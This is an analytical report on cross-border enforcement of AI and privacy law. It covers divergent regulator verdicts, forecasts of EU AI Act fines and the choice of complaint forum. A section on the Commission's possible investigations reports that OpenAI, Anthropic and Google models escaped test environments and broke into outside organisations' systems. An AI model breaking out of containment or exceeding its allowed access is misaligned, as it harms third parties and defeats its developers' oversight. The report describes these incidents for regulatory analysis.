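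Meta had not paused its training in Brazil as it had in Europe. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority suspended the training and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais, about €8,400. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta had cut the number of clicks needed to object from eight to three and promised to leave out data from people under 18. The binding order in Brazil thus stopped Meta for two months, while the voluntary pause in Europe lasted almost a year, partly because Ireland asked the EDPB for a formal opinion in the meantime.

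Canada's federal commissioner also treated companies differently under the same law, accepting OpenAI's promises but not those of X and xAI, which had refused to suspend their image tool. The harm from sexualised deepfakes was also more serious and more immediate than the harm in the OpenAI case, so cooperation explains only part of the difference.

A company can also influence the verdict by changing its product or its legal position. Retiring its early models made it easier for OpenAI to settle with Canada's federal office, and its establishment in Ireland took its case away from every other European authority. But companies choose these responses partly because of what a regulator demands. DeepSeek's dealings with AGCM suggest that good behaviour can result from a mild demand as well as lead to a mild verdict.

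### The powers a regulator holds

Doctrine determines whether a regulator finds a breach, and the regulator's powers determine what it can do about one. Differences in powers best explain why regulators responded differently to Grok. Indonesia could block the chatbot, while Canada's commissioner could only make recommendations.

A regulator's powers can also cover only part of a product, as with Grok under Britain's Online Safety Act. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) describes a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, which covers AI harms on platforms but not standalone chatbots.

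Differences in legal powers explain less when several regulators have the same powers, as the EU authorities did with Clearview. The other causes don't explain their different sanctions well either, so the most plausible remaining explanation is the judgment of the officials in charge.

### Ranking the causes by stage

A simple hypothesis is that which cases regulators open depends on attention, how fast they act and which remedy they choose depend on their powers and posture, and what survives in court depends on doctrine and competence (the legal power to decide a case). The cases support the last part best and the first part least.

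Attention explains the rush of cases on ChatGPT in 2023, on DeepSeek's privacy practices in early 2025 and on Grok in January 2026. But rival companies' complaints started the Brazilian and EU cases about WhatsApp, Italy was already investigating Meta when the terms changed, and privacy groups complained about Clearview in several countries at once. AGCM opened three investigations into chatbot warnings without a comparable scandal. Legal thresholds decided which authorities could open a case on the Inflection deal. Pressure from a scandal or a well-prepared complaint therefore matters most in whether a regulator opens a case, followed by legal thresholds and then resources, except in mergers, where thresholds matter most. The ranking of resources is the least certain, because regulators rarely publish the cases they decline. New Zealand's regulator received a well-prepared complaint about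 Microsoft but did not investigate.

The hypothesis does not cover whether regulators find a breach, and those who get as far as deciding this usually agree. When they differ, the main reason by far is legal doctrine, which explains why Quebec's regulator said nothing about the accuracy of ChatGPT.

Differences in remedies depend most on the regulators' powers, then on the company's behaviour, then on the regulators' posture. Posture matters most for the speed of interim measures. The Canadian ChatGPT case is the main exception. British Columbia's statute explains the verdict there better than the hypothesis does, under which the federal and British Columbian offices would have differed because only British Columbia could issue orders. British Columbia did not use that power in May.

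Competence, meaning a regulator's legal authority to act, explains the most differences in court, followed by doctrine. The Garante lost on competence, and so did the European Commission in the Illumina case, which ended its interest in Inflection. Britain's ICO lost in 2023 over the reach of the law and won on the same question in 2025. A court overturned Luxembourg's fine against Amazon because the regulator had not assessed fault. The judges did not find that the company had behaved lawfully in any of these cases. Courts do sometimes disagree with a regulator on that question, as one did in the older case of the Belgian postal company bpost. Temporary suspensions can depend on other questions, such as proportionality. A Brazilian court suspended CADE's WhatsApp order and later restored it because it considered the order proportionate.

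### Is divergence a fault?

Critics of divergence think it is unfair to the people the law protects. Someone in Milan and someone in Madrid have the same rights under the GDPR, so it is hard to justify a system in which only one of them gets a decision. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that fragmented enforcement of EU digital laws risks contradicting the EU's principles, including its protection of fundamental rights.

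A second complaint is that companies can influence who judges them. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network, an informal group of regulators, has warned against "regulatory forum shopping". The concern is sharpest for Ireland. In September 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as a data protection commissioner. According to PPC Land, noyb objected that a former lobbyist would supervise the industry for all of Europe. Sweeney's appointment came after the Irish verdicts on Meta and X in 2024, so it can't explain them, but people in other countries depend on Irish appointments and have no say in them.

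Divergence may also hurt small companies. *AI at Risk in the EU* cites the split between Italy's ban on DeepSeek and other authorities' investigations as a source of uncertainty for start-ups, and recommends a stronger EDPB. DeepSeek is a poor example because the company denied that the GDPR applied to it, a mistake start-ups can easily avoid. The argument works better for legitimate interest, where a developer that wants to comply may be unable to find out how much filtering each authority expects.

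Defenders of differentiated enforcement reply that uniform enforcement is not always effective. *Finding balance between differentiated enforcement and a European level playing field*, from EULEN, a network of EU law researchers, points out that enforcement often has to adapt to local economic, legal and social conditions. In *Beyond in or Out*, the political scientist Princen presents differences in how member states implement EU law as a way to manage diversity that the EU system explicitly leaves room for. Tech Policy Press's *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* describes a trade-off in which central enforcement offers consistency and national enforcement is more sensitive to context.

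Another argument, which researchers on EU regulation call experimentalism, is that authorities can try different methods, compare the results and improve the common rules. In a small example from the WhatsApp cases, Italy's early order produced evidence that Gomes, the Brazilian commissioner, used within months to answer Meta's claim that chatbots overloaded its systems. Canada may also learn from its split over ChatGPT, because legislators can now compare Quebec's recently modernised privacy law with the three that have not been modernised. Scassa observes that the Quebec law's strictness towards OpenAI could mean either that it protects people better or that it gets in the way of useful technology.

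Trying different approaches teaches regulators little if nobody records the results. The authorities that sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland, for example, left no published findings. Different verdicts are easiest to defend when elected legislatures have chosen different rules, as in Canada, or when regulators try different urgent measures and give their reasons. They are hardest to defend when people with the same rights get different protection because of where a company opened an office.

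Better institutional design could remove some of the less defensible differences, but probably not all. *Decentralized but Coordinated* identifies two structural problems in the GDPR's system for cross-border cases: it does not cover companies without an EU establishment, and it cannot resolve some conflicts between authorities. DeepSeek illustrates the first problem and the Rome judgment is close to the second. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello found that national differences return during implementation even when EU legislators choose to centralise enforcement.

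### How other cases could change the ranking

These cases are famous and most involve large foreign companies, and both facts affect the ranking of causes. Ordinary complaints, such as a dispute with an employer over access to a personnel file, attract no press coverage and seldom cross a border. In a sample of those complaints, posture would explain little and resources would probably matter more, because authorities would differ mainly in how many complaints they finish. Such a sample would also allow a proper test of the effect of attention, which is not possible with the famous cases.

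The ranking of causes also depends on the mix of laws in the sample. With more mergers, doctrine would rank higher as a cause of differences at the opening stage, because each country sets its own merger thresholds. A sample of cases in which a dozen regulators did the same thing would show how often these causes are present without producing any divergence. That could weaken the case for regulators' powers as a cause in particular, since regulators with very different powers may often reach the same result by negotiation.

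Companies also choose which verdicts reach a judge. They tend to appeal large fines and rarely challenge warnings or commitments they offered themselves. Competence may therefore dominate in court partly because large fines give lawyers a reason to raise every possible objection, and judges can stop at the first that succeeds. Two pending questions could change this picture. If Italy's Court of Cassation restored the fine on OpenAI, the explanation based on posture would lose its best example at the appeal stage. If the English Court of Appeal sided with Clearview, the ICO would have lost twice on the reach of a law that European regulators had all read the other way.

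## Forecasting the enforcement of AI rules

A company pays a fine only after a regulator has opened a case, found a breach and chosen to fine, and usually after a court has upheld the decision. A forecaster can use earlier cases to estimate the probability of each step separately. This method suits the EU's AI Act because the European Commission could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 and has not announced a fine.

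### Who enforces the AI Act

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and developers build them into many products. The European Commission enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

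Which authority supervises a finished product depends on who built the product and who built the underlying model. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office alone now supervises products whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. The exceptions include critical infrastructure, courts and some systems of police forces and banks. National authorities supervise nearly everything else. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a travel agency's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model.

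| Rules | Enforcer | Apply from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Commission | August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Telling users about AI, labelling deepfakes | AI Office or national authority | 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
| Ban on undressing apps | AI Office or national authority | 2 December 2026 | 7% or €35 million |
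| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027 | 3% or €15 million |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | National authorities | 2 August 2028 | 3% or €15 million |

The Omnibus postponed both sets of high-risk duties, so forecasters should expect almost no fines for biased hiring software before December 2027, whatever regulators think of the software.

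### The ban on undressing apps

Since 2 December the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the ban if the system exists to produce such material, or if it is a general image tool that lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result.

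A violation is easy to prove against an app built to undress people in pictures. General image tools will cause more disagreement, because authorities will have to decide how good a safeguard must be. Grok is also a hard example because many of the January pictures put people in bikinis, and a picture that does not show intimate parts or explicit activity may fall outside the ban. The ban came too late to cover those pictures anyway. If Grok produces banned images on X now, the AI Office is responsible for enforcement, because X is one of the largest platforms.

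Many undressing apps have small or anonymous operators. A national authority may find a breach quickly but then struggle to collect a fine, as European authorities did with Clearview.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

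According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In its requests, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, but the Commission says the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so it is difficult to interpret how it applies to unreleased models.

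The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these break-ins. The Commission has a better argument if the developer later released the model, because a proper assessment of a released model's risks should cover what it did in testing. If the model was never released, the developer's reading of the text is stronger. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which suggests that the Commission may focus more on developers' procedures than on the models.

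Timing could cause another dispute. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach before the Commission gained the power to fine, so the company could argue that the Commission may not fine it for earlier conduct. The Commission could reply that the duties already applied. The same question affects the breach that is otherwise simplest to prove. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages.

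Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Reports of planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's case may be at an earlier stage because it disclosed its incident later. If the Commission never investigates Google, a single regulator will have treated similar conduct differently, and neither legal doctrine nor the division of powers among countries will explain the difference.

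### What central enforcement changes

Central enforcement removes several causes of divergence over general-purpose models. With one enforcer, a company cannot move a case by opening an office in Dublin, as happened with Italy's case against OpenAI. There is also one court system, so national judges cannot reach conflicting conclusions as they did over Clearview. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

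The Commission may fine a provider only if the breach was intentional or negligent. Luxembourg's regulator failed to examine this question of fault before fining Amazon. The Commission will also have to defend its reading of the research exemption. A forecaster should therefore worry less about whether the authority has jurisdiction and more about the scope of the Act and proof of fault.

One drawback of centralised enforcement is that if the Commission decides not to pursue a model's developer under the AI Act, no national authority can pursue it instead, although privacy and consumer authorities can still use their own laws. In 2023, by contrast, national authorities had equal power over ChatGPT, so Italy could act while the others hesitated. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority can request an assessment of a product that the AI Office supervises, and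 the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act, giving reasons if it refuses.

Resources matter in Brussels too. Before its new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The whole office was about half the size of the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act (DSA). Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, money and technical expertise. The Omnibus may help by letting the office recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on products, but fines go to the general EU budget.

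For other AI systems, the old causes of divergence mostly remain. The law firm CMS counts about 2,000 national authorities in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* and warns of fragmentation. Another firm, A&O Shearman, expects differences in expertise to produce inconsistent enforcement (*Zooming in on AI*). Member states write their own penalty rules within the Act's limits, and national courts hear the appeals. Under the Act, a country that restricts an AI system must tell the others, which can object, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. That procedure can settle a dispute over a restriction, but it cannot make an inactive authority open a case.

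### Multiplying the stages

The chance that a company ends up paying a fine is the product of five probabilities:

P(paid) = P(opening) × P(finding | opening) × P(fine | finding) × P(survival | fine) × P(payment | survival)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(fine | finding), for example, is the chance of a fine once the regulator has found a breach. The method fails if a forecaster replaces this probability with the share of all complaints that end in a fine, which is about 1.3 per cent for European data protection authorities.

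Splitting a forecast into steps exposes assumptions that a single guess would hide. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The steps also depend on different things. Attention and complaints affect whether a regulator opens a case, legal doctrine affects whether it finds a breach, and its powers and the company's behaviour affect the sanction.

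Most forecasting questions have a deadline, so delays need estimates too. For a fine announced by a date *T*, the formula stops at the fine and adds a timing factor:

P(fine by *T*) = P(opening) × P(finding | opening) × P(fine | finding) × P(decision by *T* | fine)

A fine that is likely in the long run can still be very unlikely next year.

### How long cases have taken

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time taken |
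|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's reward scheme (DSA) | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 days |
| X's paid verification ticks, advertising archive and data access (DSA) | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 24 months |
| Meta's scam advertisements (DSA) | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | 31 months, unfinished |
| Grok on X (DSA) | 26 January 2026 | No preliminary findings | 10 months, unfinished |
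| ChatGPT in Italy (GDPR) | 30 March 2023 | €15 million fine, 2 November 2024, later annulled | 19 months |
| WhatsApp's privacy notices in Ireland (GDPR) | December 2018 | €225 million fine, August 2021 | 32 months |
| TikTok's transfers to China in Ireland (GDPR) | September 2021 | €530 million fine, April 2025 | 43 months |

The unfinished cases belong in the table because leaving them out would make enforcement look faster than it is. The TikTok Lite case finished quickly because the company agreed to withdraw the scheme. The fine on X is the closest precedent for an AI Act fine because the Commission followed a similar procedure to the one under the AI Act, with an opening, preliminary findings, a reply and a decision. The Commission issued its preliminary findings seven months after opening the case and the fine 17 months later.

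The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fining model providers. After the Commission issues preliminary findings, the provider can see the file and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court. The October requests may therefore have given the Commission until 2031.

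The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market. It may do so before opening proceedings if there appears to be a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. Unlike in competition law, the damage need not be irreparable. Interim measures do not include a fine, so a forecast about fines should not count them.

From 2 April 2027, a new EU procedural regulation will set deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the other authorities a draft decision, and it can extend this by 12 months for a complex case. A simpler cooperation procedure has a limit of 12 months. A standard case that began on the first day would need a draft by about July 2028, or July 2029 with the extension. The rules do not cover cases already open, so they will not speed up Ireland's handling of the ChatGPT files.

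Those deadlines would have considerably shortened TikTok's case, which took 43 months. But they do not shorten appeals, which have lasted years for the largest Irish fines. A forecaster should therefore assume shorter delays for new GDPR findings after 2027 and leave the delays before payment unchanged.

### Worked example: a fine by the end of 2027

Suppose the question is whether the Commission will announce a fine under the AI Act against any provider of a general-purpose model by 31 December 2027. The estimates below are illustrative judgments informed by the cases.

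| Step | Estimate | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens proceedings over the summer incidents around January 2027 | 80% | Bloomberg's report, though officials were still assessing the replies |
| It finds a breach | 45% | The research exemption is disputed, and the companies may offer commitments |
| It imposes a fine | 80% | It fined X, and a finding without a penalty would be a weak start for a new law |
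| It decides within 12 months of opening | 12% | The fine on X took 24 months |

The 12 per cent estimate assumes that half of the cases ending in a fine take more than 24 months and that about two-thirds take between 13 and 44 months. It uses a lognormal distribution, a standard choice for durations because a few cases take far longer than the rest. Public attention and the absence of a dispute over the lead authority could make the AI cases quicker than X's. A small safety staff, an untested law and the fear of losing in court could make them slower. The estimate assumes that these influences cancel out.

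Multiplying the first three figures gives a 29 per cent chance that the Commission eventually fines a company over these incidents. Multiplying by the timing factor as well gives a 3.5 per cent chance of a fine by the end of 2027.

The question covers any provider, so a fine for misleading answers or for failing to publish a summary of training data would also count. The Commission could impose one without settling the research exemption. Such cases can be short. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information in a merger review, five months after sending its formal objections. Adding a 3 per cent chance of a fine of this kind brings the total to about 6 per cent.

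Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most. The starting point is the 3.5 per cent for the summer incidents alone.

| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Result | Optimistic value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50% | 2.2% | 95% | 4.1% |
| Finding | 25% | 1.9% | 65% | 5.0% |
| Fine after a finding | 60% | 2.6% | 95% | 4.1% |
| Typical time to a fine | 36 months | 0.9% | 18 months | 7.2% |

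The estimate depends most on how long cases take, which is also the assumption with the most historical evidence behind it. Even if the Commission were certain to open proceedings, the estimate would still be low. Moving the deadline to the end of 2029 has a much larger effect, raising the estimate from 3.5 to 22 per cent, because about three-quarters of cases that end in a fine would have finished by then.

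By a similar calculation, the chance that OpenAI or Anthropic eventually pays a fine is about 20 per cent, if a fine has a 75 per cent chance of surviving appeal at least in part and a surviving fine has a 95 per cent chance of being paid. The 95 per cent figure is high because both companies, unlike Clearview, have customers in Europe. But the chance of a final payment before the end of 2027 is well under 1 per cent.

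The weakest part of the calculation is the 45 per cent probability of a finding. No court has ruled on the research exemption, and the few finished DSA cases involved different conduct. Another reasonable forecaster could choose 25 or 65 per cent.

### Published predictions and their record

Numerical forecasts of AI enforcement seem to be rare, and no one appears to have published a scored record of them, so there is no good way to check whether these forecasters tend to be too confident.

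At least one informal prediction failed. An official promised a second European decision on OpenAI shortly after Italy's, but it had not appeared more than a year later. Bloomberg reported that the Commission may open proceedings in December or January, which is a more useful prediction because anyone can check it on 1 February 2027.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast that proceedings will open scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they do not, while a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25. One result is weak evidence of skill, so a forecaster should score many cases. Scoring each stage of enforcement separately would show, for instance, whether someone predicts the opening of proceedings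 well but expects fines too soon.

### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the science ministry enforces it. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

Under the law, a company can be fined only for not telling users that a service uses AI, not appointing a local representative when required, or disobeying a corrective order. A company that neglects its safety duties would therefore usually receive an order first, and it could avoid a fine by obeying.

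A forecast of Korean enforcement by the end of 2027 differs from the European one at nearly every stage. Korean cases are more likely to finish in time because they are simpler. Korea's privacy commission needed only about four months to fine OpenAI over the 2023 data leak. The chance that the ministry opens a case that leads to a fine is probably lower, because the grace period leaves at most 11 months before the end of 2027 and the ministry can rely on orders instead. A fine is much more likely to survive a court challenge and be paid, since few companies would spend more on lawyers than on the fine. Korea could easily collect an AI fine before the EU does, but that would be almost no evidence of which government regulates AI more strictly.

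### Signals that should change a forecast

Some news should move the EU estimate much less than the headlines suggest. If the Commission opens proceedings in January, the first probability rises from 80 to 100 per cent, and the forecast for the end of 2027 rises only from 3.5 to 4.3 per cent. Other developments matter more:

- Preliminary findings by June 2027 could justify an estimate of around 19 per cent, assuming an 85 per cent chance of a final finding, a 90 per cent chance of a fine after it and a 25 per cent chance of a decision in time. X waited 17 months between these stages.
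- An offer of commitments should lower the chance of a fine, because the Commission may accept them instead.
- A court ruling or official guidelines on the research exemption would change the chance of a finding in either direction.
- Evidence that the break-ins harmed organisations in the EU, which the Commission has asked about, would strengthen its case.
- A large increase in the AI Office's safety staff would shorten delays, though not within a few months.
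- Another serious incident should raise the chance of new proceedings or interim measures. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its independent experts on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

Older models lose their exemption on 2 August 2027. Conduct involving those models could then lead to new cases, but hardly any would end in a fine by December.

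### Wording traps

A forecast can go wrong when the question doesn't clearly define the event it counts. In October, Constantin's article described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but in December the Commission said it had only requested information. A question about whether the Commission will "open proceedings under Article 101" would avoid the disputes that the word "investigate" would cause, because the implementing regulation describes that step.

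Dates cause similar problems. The Garante announced its fine on OpenAI almost seven weeks after imposing it. A forecasting question that closed between those dates would have had a different answer depending on whether it was about the decision or the announcement.

A forecast of a fine also needs to define the amount. A maximum of 3 per cent of turnover only limits the fine, and the final amount can differ from the provisional one, as it did for Clearview in Britain. A company may also pay a fine years after it is announced, or never, as with the fines under appeal in Ireland and Clearview's unpaid fines.

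A good forecasting question also names the law and the company's role. If the Commission fines X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, that is AI enforcement in the ordinary sense but not a fine under the AI Act. The question should specify, too, whether binding commitments count as a sanction. If they do, forecasters should expect results much sooner than if only fines count, as the TikTok Lite and X cases show.

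## Choosing where to complain

The delays that make an early AI Act fine unlikely also matter to people who want a company to change its conduct. Someone who objects to an AI product can often take the same facts to a privacy, competition or consumer authority, or to a court. These forums differ in speed, cost and what they can order. Opponents of Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts tried several routes in little more than a year, which allows a good comparison.

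### Who can complain, and to whom

Under the GDPR, people can complain about the use of their data, free of charge, to the data protection authority in the EU country where they live or work, or where the alleged breach happened. They can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, which is how noyb usually works. Some countries also let organisations act without authorisation. Complainants can sue an authority that gives them no news of the case for three months. noyb has sued German authorities over years of inactivity on complaints about websites that make visitors either pay or accept tracking.

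A competition complaint to the European Commission requires a legitimate interest, which rivals usually have and consumer associations can have. Complainants can urge the Commission to order interim measures but have no right to them, because the Commission orders them only on its own initiative.

Anyone can report a company to a consumer authority, but the authority decides whether to act, as Consumer NZ's complaint about Microsoft showed. British law gives designated consumer groups a stronger right, the "super-complaint", to which the CMA must publish a response within 90 days.

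Approved non-profit organisations can bring collective actions on behalf of many consumers under a 2020 EU directive, seeking an order to stop a practice, compensation, or both. Austria and Ireland have approved noyb, which can therefore sue in any member state, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 noyb began preparing its first possible case, against the credit agency CRIF.

The remaining option is to ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop a practice. Individuals can do this in the country where they live. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms* describes a 2025 Amsterdam case in which a user argued that Meta's opt-out from AI training was insufficient. German consumer associations can also seek injunctions. A lawsuit usually costs more than a complaint, but it avoids the GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases.

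### Eleven complaints and a pause

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it wanted to train its Llama language models on public posts by adults in Europe. It then told users that a new privacy policy would apply from 26 June and offered them a form to object. On 6 June noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, including Ireland, Germany, Italy and Norway, and asked them to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. noyb (2024) argued that Meta needed people's consent, that it could not separate sensitive data from the rest, and that users apparently could not have their data removed later.

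Meta agreed to pause on 14 June, eight days after noyb's complaints. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, attributes the pause to concerns the commission had raised and does not mention noyb. But about a week before the complaints, the commission had told Euronews (2024) that its enquiries "have been addressed". Norway's authority had also publicly doubted that the plan was legal, and a German consumer association had sent Meta a warning letter. The complaints probably helped because they gave ten other authorities a reason to consider urgent bans, and Ireland could make those bans unnecessary by getting Meta to stop.

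In September Ireland asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, and the Board adopted one on 17 December. Meta revised its plan by making the objection form easier to use, giving people more notice and adding filters. In April 2025 it announced that training would start on 27 May. Ireland did not ban the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on its safeguards. None of the 11 authorities appears to have published a decision on noyb's complaints.

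Meta also paused its training plans in Britain in June 2024, at the ICO's request, but announced in September that it would go ahead with a simpler objection form. The ICO said it had not approved the training and would monitor it. The pause lasted about three months in Britain and eleven in the EU. The ICO had no EU partners to consult, whereas the EDPB's opinion alone took three and a half months.

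### The injunction that failed

The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May 2025. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the next day, four days before training began. It could decide the case even though Ireland's regulator was the lead authority, because the GDPR allows claims in the courts of the country where the affected people live.

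The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, rests on a summary examination of the law and facts. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and needed large amounts of data. They found that only people who posted on or after 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had originally announced, could reasonably have expected AI training. The court still allowed Meta to use older posts, because users could object or make the posts private.

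People who appear in someone else's posts have no such control. The court considered the effect on them fairly small, partly because Meta removed some identifying details and a model is unlikely to reproduce a fact that occurs only once in its training data.

The GDPR also generally prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health or politics. It makes an exception for what people have clearly made public about themselves, but the judges agreed that this does not cover what others post about them. They relied on a ruling about search engines to hold that the prohibition would apply to such posts only after the person concerned asked for removal. This is the weakest step in the judgment, because people cannot ask Meta to remove a post they don't know about. The court said that a full trial might require a referral to the Court of Justice.

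The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The judges decided that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set was not "combining", because Meta did not link a person's accounts on the two services.

Pesch (2025), a law professor, strongly criticised the ruling in *AI hot mess*. She spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of whom was involved on the association's side, and both reported that the judges had expressed the opposite view there. She also objected to the weight the court gave to the Irish authority's statement, which was one page long, cited no article of the GDPR and appeared the night before the hearing. The law firm Freshfields (2025), by contrast, found the dismissal convincing. The judges balanced the interests in detail themselves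 rather than simply deferring to Ireland, but they cited Ireland's decision not to ban the training as support.

The refusal also ended a separate attempt to stop Meta. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, had opened an urgency procedure, seeking to ban the training in Germany for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). He dropped the procedure on 27 May, in agreement with the other German authorities (Digital Policy Alert, *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order*). Meta began training the same day.

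On 27 June, a Dutch foundation, SOMI, asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein for a similar injunction. The court dismissed the application on 12 August because the matter was no longer urgent enough. SOMI had applied 74 days after Meta announced the plan and a month after training began.

Speed matters when choosing where to complain because training is hard to undo. The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a late objection covers only future training, since nobody can remove the influence of data a model has already learned from.

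| Route | Began | What it won | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| noyb's complaints in 11 countries | 6 June 2024 | A voluntary pause, then better safeguards | 8 days to the pause, which lasted 347 days |
| ICO's request in Britain | June 2024 | A pause and a simpler objection form | About 3 months |
| Brazilian authority's order | 2 July 2024 | A binding suspension, an easier objection process and no use of minors' data | 59 days |
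| Injunction in Cologne | 12 May 2025 | Nothing | 11 days to a refusal |
| Injunction in Schleswig-Holstein | 27 June 2025 | Nothing | 46 days to a dismissal |

Pressure on regulators achieved more than either lawsuit, but it only delayed the training and added safeguards. Meta did not have to ask for consent anywhere. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, argued that consent was practical because Meta would have enough data for training if 10 per cent of its roughly 400 million European users agreed, according to Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI*.

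### Later cases

LinkedIn followed the same path as Meta in Ireland. In March 2025 it told the Irish Data Protection Commission that it planned to train AI on its members' data starting in November. After the Commission objected, LinkedIn reduced the amount of data, improved its notices and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. The Commission says in its annual report that it "has not approved or found compliant" the training, so a complainant could still challenge it.

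German consumer groups have had more success in court over advertising. The Cologne Regional Court, which ranks below the court that ruled on Meta, held that Snapchat needs explicit consent to use what people tell its chatbot, My AI, for advertising, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026). The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, brought the claim, and its *Urteil* emphasises the use of minors' data. The federation has also sued Meta and Ray-Ban over their smart glasses. The Snapchat ruling does not contradict the one on Meta, because it concerned private conversations and advertising, where the case for requiring consent is much stronger.

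### When to complain in several countries

In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International and two other groups complained about Clearview AI in Austria, Britain, France, Greece and Italy. All five authorities eventually found a breach, and all but Austria's fined the company. France issued an order after about seven months, Italy fined the company after nine and Greece after fourteen. Austria took two years, so groups that had complained only there would have waited longest and seen no fine.

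Parallel complaints also limit the effect of a defeat in one country. A British tribunal's 2023 ruling for Clearview did not affect the Italian, French or Greek decisions.

Filing complaints in several countries repeats work. Each complaint needs a person affected in that country and someone who knows the local language and procedure, and each authority has to examine the same service again. The extra complaints also did not make the fines against Clearview easier to collect.

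Filing complaints in several countries worked against Clearview partly because the company had no lead authority. Meta's lead authority is the Irish regulator, so noyb's 11 complaints could not lead to 11 final decisions. They were useful because they raised the threat of urgent national bans. In August 2024, noyb also filed complaints against X in eight countries, according to Fortune (2024). The Irish regulator had already taken X to court, but noyb wanted a full investigation, including into what had happened to data that X had already used.

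### Matching the forum to the aim

| Aim | Forum | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
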